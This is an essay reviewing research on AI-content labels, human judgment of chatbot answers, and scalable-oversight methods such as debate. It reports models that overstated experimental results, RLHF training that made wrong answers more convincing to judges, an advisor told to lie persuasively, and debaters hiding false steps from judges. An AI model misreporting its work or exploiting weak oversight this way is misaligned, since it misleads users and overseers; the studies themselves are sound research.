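|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 70 | 40 | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| Label that only lowers trust | 60 | 30 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Label that improves discernment | 70 | 20 | 1.37 | 0.16 |

Researchers often measure discernment by sensitivity, *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of true claims that a reader believes, *F* is the share of false ones, and *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve (70% becomes 0.52 and 40% becomes −0.25). A reader who guesses has a *d′* of 0. Bias, *c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) ÷ 2, is positive for a reader who leans towards disbelief.

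With the label that only lowers trust, readers still judge 130 of the 200 posts correctly, the same as with no label. Such a label can still be useful if most labelled posts are false. If 900 of 1,000 labelled posts are false, it stops readers from believing 90 false posts and 10 true ones. If 900 are true, the numbers are reversed. This kind of label therefore does more harm as honest writers use AI more.

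### What experiments find about discernment

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) measured sensitivity and bias directly in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, presented at a conference in April 2026. They asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union whether the claims in social media posts were true. Each post had a caption and a picture, and both true and false claims appeared with human-made and AI-generated pictures. One group saw no labels, a second saw "AI-Generated" on every AI picture, and a third saw labels that were sometimes missing or wrong.

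The results mostly fit the idea that people take an AI label to mean "false". Participants correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims with AI pictures when the pictures were labelled, compared with 82.1% when they were not. But labels also made participants less likely to believe true claims with AI pictures and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones. If labels had made participants think harder about the truth, they would have judged all the posts better.

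Overall, sensitivity (how well readers told true claims from false ones) was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. A reader with average scores would believe about 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones without labels, and about 40% and 25% with them. The difference is tiny and only just statistically significant, so I would conclude only that these labels did not make people better judges, not that labels make them worse.

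Some of the lost belief in true claims may have been reasonable, since a picture stops being evidence of an event once the viewer learns that AI made it, but this reasoning doesn't apply to text.

The main experiments on text are in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024). In the first, 1,976 Americans saw 16 news headlines, half of them true, in either the original wording or a version by ChatGPT. Participants rated how accurate each headline was or how willing they would be to share it. The label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points, and the label "False" lowered them by 9.33. The AI label had a similar effect on true and false headlines, and it lowered ratings even when a human had written the headline. Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more accurate than the originals.

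This pattern predates the current labels. Pennycook and colleagues (2022) ran two experiments with 4,034 Americans, who rated headlines as less accurate when they thought AI had written them, whether the headlines were true or false.

An experiment in China had a worse result. Lin and Zhang showed 433 people eight short posts about health science, four correct and four false, some with a red warning that AI had generated the text. The warning lowered the credibility of correct posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of false ones. A general dislike of AI can't explain this, because it would lower both. The finding about false posts needs to be repeated with other texts before anyone relies on it, but it is some evidence that a warning can do harm.

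More informative labels may do better. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) tested an indicator of a text's "provenance density" and found that it improved readers' discernment compared with a plain AI label or no label. Readers could still accept misconceptions that had a high provenance density.

### What readers think the label means

Altay and Gilardi's second experiment, with 3,003 people in the United States and Britain, examined why readers distrust the label "AI-generated." Some participants were told it meant that a journalist had written the article and AI had improved its clarity and style, others that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources, and others that AI had chosen the topic and written everything. The label lowered ratings only among people who were given the last definition or no definition, so readers apparently assume, unless told otherwise, that AI worked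 without human supervision.

That assumption will often be wrong, so a label can be accurate and still leave a false impression. The reason for using AI seems to matter too. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study by Li and Lu in which people responded better to AI-generated news images when told that the images protected someone's privacy than when told that they saved money. Even so, they trusted the news organisation less than if it had used photographs.

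A label can also warn about harm instead of describing how the content was made. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw a post with an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had flagged as misleading. The label "AI-Generated" reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, and "Manipulated" reduced it by 0.27. In the second experiment, a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34. A drop of 0.14 would move an average participant to about the 44th percentile of belief, and a drop of 0.34 to about the 37th.

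Every claim in these experiments was misleading, so any loss of belief was an improvement. The results therefore show which label lowered belief the most, but not how much each would lower belief in true claims.

A "False" label gives the result of a content evaluation, whereas an "AI-generated" label gives only provenance. Unsurprisingly, the "False" label has more effect on belief, and Altay and Gilardi recommend labelling false AI content as false. This takes more work than labelling origin, which software can do automatically, because somebody has to investigate each claim first.

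### Why unlabelled content can seem more authentic

Labels on some posts can change how people see the rest. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested this in April 2025 with 877 German Instagram users. Everyone saw 12 posts, six with real photographs and six with AI-made or AI-altered pictures. One group saw three of the six AI pictures labeled "AI-generated", a second saw three labeled "Misleading", and a third saw no labels. Participants then rated whether the event in each post had really happened.

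The two labels lowered perceived authenticity by almost the same amount, 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations. This doesn't contradict Wittenberg and colleagues, because the small print under both labels mentioned AI. Perceived authenticity rose by 0.057 standard deviations for pictures without a label, about a fifth of the drop for labelled ones. If that increase applied equally to every unlabelled picture, then in a feed with five unlabelled fakes for each labelled one, the labels would create about as much false belief as they removed.

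But some of the increase was justified. In the groups with labels, six of the nine unlabelled pictures were real, compared with six of twelve pictures in the group without labels. A participant who worked this out should have trusted the unlabelled pictures more. The increase also seemed larger for real photographs than for unlabelled fakes, though the study was too small to be sure.

The mistake in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment is harder to defend, because a missing AI label is some evidence that a camera took the picture but no evidence that the caption is true.

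Researchers first noticed this kind of spillover with fact-checking labels and called it the implied truth effect. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), it persists even after the labelling policy is explained to people. Pawelczyk and colleagues mention that marking some stories as verified worked as a remedy for fact-checks, because a missing label no longer suggested that a story had passed a check. Altay and Gilardi found no spillover for headlines, so spillover from AI labels may be limited to pictures.

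### When a label changes beliefs about origin and nothing else

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label attributing the message to an expert AI model, others saw one attributing it to a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the participants who saw a label, 92% believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far their views moved, how accurate they found the message or whether they would share it. Compared with no label, the AI label is unlikely to have reduced persuasion by more than about two points.

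A warning that something is fake may not remove its influence. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral offence, after warning some of them that the video was fake. According to Red Sky Alliance's *Exposed Deepfakes Can Still Cloud Judgement*, the video influenced even viewers who said they believed the warning. This is worrying for laws that rely on disclosure, since these viewers already had all the information a label could have provided about the video's origin.

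### Why the studies seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers labelled different kinds of text. A headline contains a claim without support, so readers have little to go on except who wrote it. The policy messages included reasons, and Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the messages' factual errors by hand. Readers who find the reasons good can accept them whoever wrote them, just as they can accept a chatbot's proof.

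Whether labels appear to work also depends on which belief researchers measure. *It Works When It Works*, a paper on two experiments with political images, reports that labels changed people's beliefs about who or what had made an image but not their beliefs about whether it was true.

Participants' existing beliefs about AI also affect the result. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, described in the paper on face evaluation, people read identical Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. They trusted a profile less when told that AI had written it, but only if they thought they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. Gallegos and colleagues called their AI an "expert", which may have cancelled out some distrust, and they note that their participants' views of AI date from 2024. Their older participants did respond less well to messages labelled as AI than to those labelled as human.

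Finally, these effects are small enough for a good study to miss. Gallegos and colleagues designed their study to detect a difference of three points. The AI label's effect on headlines was smaller than that, so a label could have had the same effect on policy messages without the study detecting it.

### What disclosure costs the person who discloses

A label also affects what readers think of the person who used AI. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) studied this for tasks ranging from writing messages to making art, and for people such as supervisors and professors. Across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, people who admitted using AI were trusted less, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. This happened whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The effect was smaller, but still present, among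 participants who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. Schilke and Reimann found that people lost even more trust if somebody else exposed their AI use.

This gives writers a reason to hide their AI use and risk being caught. Suppose that admitting to AI use lowers readers' trust in a writer by 10 points and being exposed lowers it by 20. She keeps more trust on average by hiding it unless her chance of being caught is above 50%. If she edits the text about as heavily as in OpenAI's test, where the detector caught 17% of passages, hiding it lowers trust in her by only 3.4 points on average. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that most platforms rely on users to label their own AI content. Under such a system, it is mainly honest people who label their content, and readers then trust them less.

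Long (2025) found in *Disclosure Dilemma* that a source lost more credibility when readers discovered its AI use late than when it disclosed this at the start. But readers who knew from the start learned less from the message. If the website's paragraph about the patient's drugs is correct, an early label could make her less likely to remember it.

### Dismissing genuine evidence as AI-made

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron pointed out that convincing fakes also help people who want to deny something real, an advantage they called the "liar's dividend". *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) applies the idea to international criminal trials. A commander filmed giving an unlawful order can say that somebody cloned his voice. He may benefit even if the judges don't believe him, for instance because the prosecution has to spend time proving the recording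 is genuine.

Experiments support part of this argument. Altay and Gilardi cite research in which telling people about deepfakes made them more likely to think that any video was fake, even a real one. People may also be too suspicious already. Participants in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' study leaned well towards disbelief, with an average bias of 0.47. *Generative AI Decreases Believability* (2025) found a slight tendency to judge online news false. Its authors, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, warn that careless teaching about generative AI could further undermine belief in genuine news.

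This is evidence of general suspicion, which a liar could exploit, but it doesn't show how often liars succeed or that labels cause the suspicion. In Altay and Gilardi's experiments, AI labels did not reduce people's trust in the news. A wrong label is more dangerous because a liar can cite it as evidence. When Altay and Gilardi labeled human-written headlines as AI-generated, those headlines lost about as much credibility as the labeled AI-generated ones did.

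People may reject a recording without a technical reason to doubt it. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines reactions to a fake recording in which the Sudanese general al-Burhan seemed to order an attack on civilians. Most commenters distrusted the post, but only 10.3% of comments mentioned AI. People mainly rejected the story because it didn't fit their politics. They were right to distrust this recording, but the same habit would lead them to reject a genuine one that didn't fit their politics.

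### A right to know who is speaking

One defence of labels is that readers may be entitled to know whether a person or a machine is addressing them, even if knowing doesn't make their beliefs more accurate. A vegetarian wants to know whether a sweet contains gelatine even if it is safe to eat. Likewise, a patient who describes her fears on a forum may care whether the sympathetic reply came from someone with the same illness, although the advice would be equally good either way. She might also not want to spend time answering a machine or let one persuade her.

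*Labeling AI-generated content*, an earlier paper that shares some authors with the study of misleading images, treats telling viewers how content was made as a goal in itself. Gallegos and colleagues likewise note that labels can help people make informed choices about what to read, though their experiment did not test this. Readers seem to want the information. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey, 75.7% of those who had seen AI labels wanted them on real platforms, and 13.5% did not.

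Wanting to know something doesn't give readers a right to know it, especially if disclosure hurts somebody else. *Beyond "Made with AI"* raises the concern that compulsory labels punish people for using a tool rather than for being inaccurate. Someone who used AI to correct her grammar in a second language could lose readers' trust for no good reason. The case for a right to know seems strongest where the reader thinks she has a relationship with the writer, as on the forum, and weakest for a weather report.

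If readers do have this right, labels should be judged by whether they give readers true beliefs about origin. Existing labels do fairly well by that standard, since most of Gallegos and colleagues' participants believed them. But in the experiments on political images, labels made people think that humans had been less involved even when AI had not made the image. Readers who see only "AI-generated" also tend to imagine that no human was involved at all. A website that respected the right would tell the patient what the machine did and what people did, for example that a chatbot wrote the paragraph and no pharmacist has checked it.

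## How well people can judge the content of AI answers

A patient who reads on a website that no pharmacist has checked its paragraph about her drugs has to judge the paragraph herself. People who think claims should be judged by their content assume that readers can do this well enough to believe right answers more often than wrong ones. Researchers have tested that assumption in several experiments. Readers did only slightly better than chance when they had only the answer, and better when they could compare it with something independent.

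### What readers can tell from the answer alone

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed each of 301 people in the United States a language model's answers to 40 questions and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be right. Some saw multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so 37% to 50% of the answers were wrong.

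In the first experiment, each answer came with the model's usual explanation. Steyvers and colleagues used the AUC to measure how well readers told right answers from wrong ones. The AUC is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. Readers scored about 0.59 or 0.60 with all three models, and on the multiple-choice questions they also overestimated the models' accuracy.

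The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers, which users don't normally see, were a much better guide, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. This information would have helped readers, but the models' explanations didn't convey it.

This signal is still far from perfect in newer models. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the usual range at 0.70 to 0.85 for realistic factual questions. In its example, a model that cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also have to withhold more than half of its correct ones. If 750 of its 1,000 answers were correct, users would see fewer than 375 of those.

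In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Readers trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare "I am sure that the answer is [A]". But longer explanations did not help them judge the answers, with an AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for none. People who thought they knew a subject well were not clearly better at judging answers about it.

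Steyvers and colleagues also varied how sure the model sounded, and readers gave lower ratings to answers that began "I am not sure". The researchers then looked only at the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's real confidence. In those cases, readers' estimates were closer to the truth, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

This did not make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate, because they rarely knew enough to improve on a doubtful answer. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The patient is in a better position because she doesn't have to work out the right answer herself. If the chatbot's answer expresses uncertainty about her two drugs, she can phone a pharmacist.

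### What explanations do to belief

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effect of explanations from that of sources. They showed 308 people in the United States answers attributed to Theta, a fictitious AI system. The researchers had prepared these answers in advance, using ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity. For each of eight two-option questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, participants read Theta's answer and then gave their own. Theta was right on four of the eight, but the researchers did not tell participants this or whether their own answers were correct.

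Some of Theta's answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. This is how often participants gave the correct answer:

| What came with Theta's answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% |
| Explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Sources | 73% | 32% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 23% |

An explanation made people more likely to agree with Theta, whether Theta's answer was right or wrong. The results for wrong answers look especially bad because the questions were deliberately hard. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered any given question correctly, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones.

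Whether an explanation does more good than harm depends on how often the AI is right. With Theta, which was right half the time, participants did best with sources and no explanation. If people behaved the same way with a system that was right 90% of the time, they would get about 74% of questions right with explanations and sources, and 69% with sources alone. Somebody who accepted every answer would get 90%. On questions like these, a reader's own judgment is worth using only if the system is unreliable or she has a specific reason to doubt it.

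Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One agreed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. Participants agreed with the self-contradictory answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations, so checking for coherence helped somewhat. But most participants accepted the self-contradictory answers, even though the explanations were short and spotting the contradictions took no special knowledge.

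Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. This would help with careless mistakes, but not with wrong answers that are internally consistent. For example, the chatbot's explanation that the body clears the patient's two drugs by different routes is consistent, and would remain so even if the drugs were dangerous together.

### Whether citations help

A citation gives the reader a source. It can also make the content easier to check, but only if the source supports the claim and the reader opens it.

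The links in the Theta experiment were unusually good, in that all of them were real and relevant and they mostly gave accurate information. When Theta's answers came without an explanation, adding links reduced agreement with its wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised agreement with its right ones from 67% to 73%.

Yet participants opened a link only about a quarter of the time, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When they did open one, they spent about twice as long on the question. If Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link reached the correct answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this difference may be due to the kind of person who checks.

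Links that people don't open can mislead them. Participants were more confident in their answers when Theta gave sources, even when Theta was wrong, and some wrote that sources made it more credible. In a separate study, 16 people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT opened links much more often (64%). Kim and colleagues warn that thinking aloud can change people's behavior, so the lower figure from the Theta study is probably closer to what people do at home.

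Outside the laboratory, the links are often worse. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) with the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with sourcing. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that 31% had significant sourcing problems. The rate was 72% for Gemini and below 25% for the other assistants. According to the EBU (2025) press release, 20% of all answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information.

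The BBC had run a similar study earlier in the year, and the share of answers with significant problems on the BBC's own questions fell from 51% to 37% between the two studies. The companies have since released several newer models, so these percentages are probably out of date. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the EBU has been looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, which would show how much has changed.

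The types of citation failure are likely to stay relevant longer than the measured failure rates. A toolkit from the EBU and BBC lists among these failures invented links, sources that readers can't easily reach, and sourcing claims that nobody can verify. Seeing an invented link may make a reader trust an answer more, unless they open it and find a reason to doubt the answer.

Karnatak and colleagues argue that users need more than a citation. They must be able to see whether the source supports the particular claim and why the system chose it, and to challenge the answer if they find it faulty. A link to the home page of a national medicines regulator would be nearly useless to the patient, even though the regulator is an excellent source, but a link to the paragraph on interactions in her drug's leaflet would let her check the chatbot's answer in a minute.

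### Whether experience with a chatbot helps

People might learn to judge a chatbot's answers by using it for a while. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with psychology students, who answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, which was in fact GPT-4.5. The researchers had instructed it to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, lying if necessary. Participants knew only that the advisor might not always be correct.

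The advisor argued for the right answer in all, half or none of a student's first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, on a question the student was unsure about. The researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment (123 students) but not in the second (128 students). The table shows the share of students the advisor persuaded in the fifth conversation.

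| Advisor's record in the first four conversations | Students saw the correct answers | Students did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

When students weren't shown the correct answers, they trusted an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row as much as one that had always been right. Even when they were shown the answers, most still gave in to the advisor that had always been wrong.

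A third experiment, with 420 students, made it harder for the AI to persuade them. The last question was now the one that the student had answered correctly with most confidence, and the advisor always argued for a wrong answer. Among students who had seen the correct answers to the earlier questions, the advisor persuaded 67% if it had a perfect record and 21% if it had always been wrong. Among students who had not seen them, it persuaded 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance. Overall, the advisor persuaded 42% of students who had a conversation with it, but only 17% of those who got a one-line message giving its answer, so much of its influence came from its arguments.

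Students' trust also started high and fell only when they saw mistakes. In a fourth experiment, participants followed AI advisors 83% of the time and human advisors 65% of the time.

These figures show how little people learn about a source from its answers alone. They don't show how often people are misled in practice, because ordinary chatbots aren't instructed to deceive their users. A programmer whose code crashes learns within seconds that something is wrong, but the patient may never find out whether the answer about her drugs was right.

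### Persuasion by weight of information

The largest experiments on persuasion suggest that an AI can be convincing mainly by providing a lot of information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in Britain talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. The models tried to persuade people of one side, and the researchers compared participants' opinions afterwards with those of a control group. A language model with web search also rated the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims that the models made, and its scores on a sample correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

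Giving facts and evidence was the most effective of the eight persuasion strategies. Models told to do this moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change.

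Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but accuracy usually fell as persuasiveness rose. When one version of GPT-4o had the instruction to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the results for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions:

| Per conversation | Average condition | Most persuasive condition |
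|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims | 0.9 | 6.6 |

The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, not the cause of the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make information up, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. After accounting for the total number of claims, they also found that more inaccurate claims were not associated with more persuasion.

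This is only a little reassuring. The most persuasive model made seven times as many false claims, which should have hurt its credibility if participants were good at spotting them. Political opinions also rest on values, so someone can change her mind without believing every claim she heard. But the results give no sign that inaccuracy put people off much.

Mercier is more optimistic. He argues that propaganda and advertising nearly always fail to persuade large groups, and that most popular false beliefs have little effect on what people do. He could add that good listeners change their minds after hearing evidence, and that most of the evidence in these conversations was accurate. He may well be right about many political opinions, but his argument is less reassuring for the patient, who will act on her belief when she next takes her pills.

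### Training on people's approval

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. If people approve of convincing mistakes, this process could teach a model to make them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that this happened in two tasks. In one, 35 people had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. In the other, 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program, and could write tests and run it. The researchers compared how often the judges accepted wrong answers from the models before and after the training. They trained the reading model once with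 scores based on judgments of similar answers and once with scores based on general preferences between chatbots.

| Wrong answers that judges accepted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, scores from similar answers | 41% | 65% |
| Reading, scores from general preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Programming | 30% | 48% |

The models had barely become more accurate. On the reading task, their invented evidence had become more convincing. On the programming task, the judges usually wrote a few simple tests, and the trained model produced faulty programs that passed them. Its programs were also harder to read, so the judges relied more on the tests.

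Later work has cast doubt on what caused this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the passages so short that about 87% of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that scored the answers never saw the passage. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to write convincing answers.

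Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used general preferences, with the full passages and a newer model. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer raised its score at the expense of accuracy. They found that the code had also cut short about a third of the programming problems, but they didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the tests with human judges.

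The original judges did accept more wrong answers, so the experiment still shows that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training has this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval can reward misleading answers, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

### When readers do catch mistakes

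The readers who did best usually had something to compare the answer with, sometimes their own knowledge. In the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, the early conversations were about questions students felt sure they could answer. In the first conversation, before the advisor had a track record, it persuaded 84% of the students it disagreed with when arguing for the truth and 57% when arguing for a falsehood. The truth had no such advantage on questions students were unsure about. The content of an answer therefore helped people most where they already had firm beliefs, but people usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know.

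Tools can make up for some missing knowledge. Before the disputed training, Wen and colleagues' programmers rejected about 70% of the faulty programs, with ten minutes for each. The readers, who had three minutes and a passage of several thousand words, rejected between 53% and 59% of the wrong answers. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but being able to run a program would plausibly help. But the same programmers did worse once the model produced faulty programs that passed simple tests.

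Experts with enough time can check AI answers very thoroughly. The journalists in the EBU study found at least a minor problem in 81% of the answers. Stenberg could pick out the few real vulnerabilities among an AI tool's findings about curl because he knew the code and could investigate each finding. A pharmacist with an interaction database can likewise judge an answer about drug interactions better than the patient can.

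But expertise helps much less if an AI's own report is the only evidence. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, describes how two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups. An AI researcher might understand every sentence of such a write-up and still be misled, because she can't tell from the text what happened in the experiments. She could check the raw results if the developers released them, or rerun the experiments, but the originals cost thousands of dollars.

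## Ways to check claims that no human can check directly

A researcher who doubts an AI's write-up of its experiments can rerun them, but for some claims nobody has that option. Suppose the patient's second drug is so new that no reference book lists the pair, and an AI system concludes that the two are safe together. Its analysis has thousands of steps and starts from data on how each drug binds to proteins in the body. A pharmacologist could read it for a month and still not know whether the conclusion follows. Marchal and colleagues worry that critical human review of AI agents' work may become obsolete as the agents take over more research.

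A track record doesn't help much for new drugs, because nobody knows the truth about enough of them to compile one. The system may have an excellent record on familiar pairs of drugs, but the patient wants to know whether that record extends to the pair she takes.

AI researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight, in which a weaker judge must supervise a system that is better at the task. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) reported an encouraging early result in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People who worked on hard questions with help from an unreliable chatbot did substantially better than the chatbot alone, and better than they did unaided.

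Oversight methods can help a judge decide whether to believe a particular answer. Developers can also use the judge's verdicts as the reward in training, hoping the system learns to give answers that hold up under scrutiny.

### Breaking a claim into parts

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes factored cognition, a method in which a person splits a difficult task into subtasks, each small enough to solve in a manageable time. For the new drug, she might ask, for example, whether it blocks the enzyme that clears the old one and whether both drugs lower blood pressure. If a question is still too hard, she splits it again. People then judge only small questions and whether the answers together justify the conclusion.

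AI can do some of the judging. *Confirmation bias* (2025) outlines recursive reward modelling, in which models trained to predict human preferences give feedback to other models, and each generation helps train a more capable one.

True claims will prevail only if the task can be split into parts that people can judge and small mistakes don't accumulate. If a conclusion depends on 1,000 steps and the checkers have a 1 in 1,000 chance of misjudging each one, the chance that they judge every step correctly is only 37%.

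### Using one AI to criticise another

People can ask a second AI to look for mistakes instead of checking every step themselves. It might report that step 412 of a drug analysis uses an adult dose with data from children. They then only have to judge whether this objection is right and whether it matters.

Using an AI critic to check claims works if the critic finds the serious mistakes and the human can recognise any it makes up. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that in earlier studies, AI critics helped people spot flaws in summaries and code but sometimes invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was also harder to criticise, so it isn't obvious that critics will keep up with the models they check.

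### Debate over a single disputed step

A critic may be wrong in ways that a human can't see, so it would help to let the first AI reply. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed turning this exchange into a contest in *AI safety via debate*. Two AIs each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. That AI wins and the other loses.

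In their example, two debaters argue about where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge now has to think only about passports, not about everything that might make one place better. Each debater picks the objection most likely to win, so the debate follows one line through a huge tree of possible arguments.

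The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and his co-authors treat as something to test by experiment.

They also show how debate could settle a count too large for the judge to do herself. In a small example, Alice says there are 19 prime numbers from 1 to 64, when there are 18. The judge can add and can check whether a single number is prime. She asks Alice for the count in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which.

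| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Half that Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 11 and 8 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 49–56 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 49–52 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 51–52 |
| 51–52 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 51 |

The judge finds that 51 is 3 × 17, so Bob wins. She has checked six sums and one number. About 30 rounds would be enough for a range of a billion. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had no false count to challenge.

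*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar hypothetical dispute about a large piece of software. The reviewer says that one function gives a wrong result. The author traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, which relies on a library of existing code. The author quotes the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the company runs a different version, so the human only has to look up the version number.

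Debate can't establish facts that nobody can verify. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever shows the coin. A debate about the new drug likewise couldn't show whether the laboratory took its measurements.

### The idea from complexity theory

Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, suggests how far debate could extend the range of questions a judge can answer. A judge working alone can answer only questions she can solve in a reasonable time, a class theorists call P. If an AI proposes answers and she checks them, she can handle the larger class NP. Checking a completed sudoku, for example, is much easier than solving one.

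Debate adds an opponent. Alice's answer to a question *q* now stands if she can make a statement *x* such that, whatever reply *y* Bob gives, the judge *H* still sides with her:

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Each further round adds another of these. If the number of rounds can grow moderately with the size of the question, debate can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. This includes determining who would win a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves. A novice who can't judge a champion's opening move can still watch two champions play and count the score at the end.

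The theorem assumes perfect debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes mistakes. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy, and they don't expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. In their only experiment, two AIs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a simple image classifier. With six pixels shown, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The pixels were always genuine, so the debaters could mislead only by choosing which ones to show.

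### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Bob could win the argument about prime numbers because he could count them himself. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe tests with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often make an argument in which neither debater can find the false step, even though both know the conclusion is false. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

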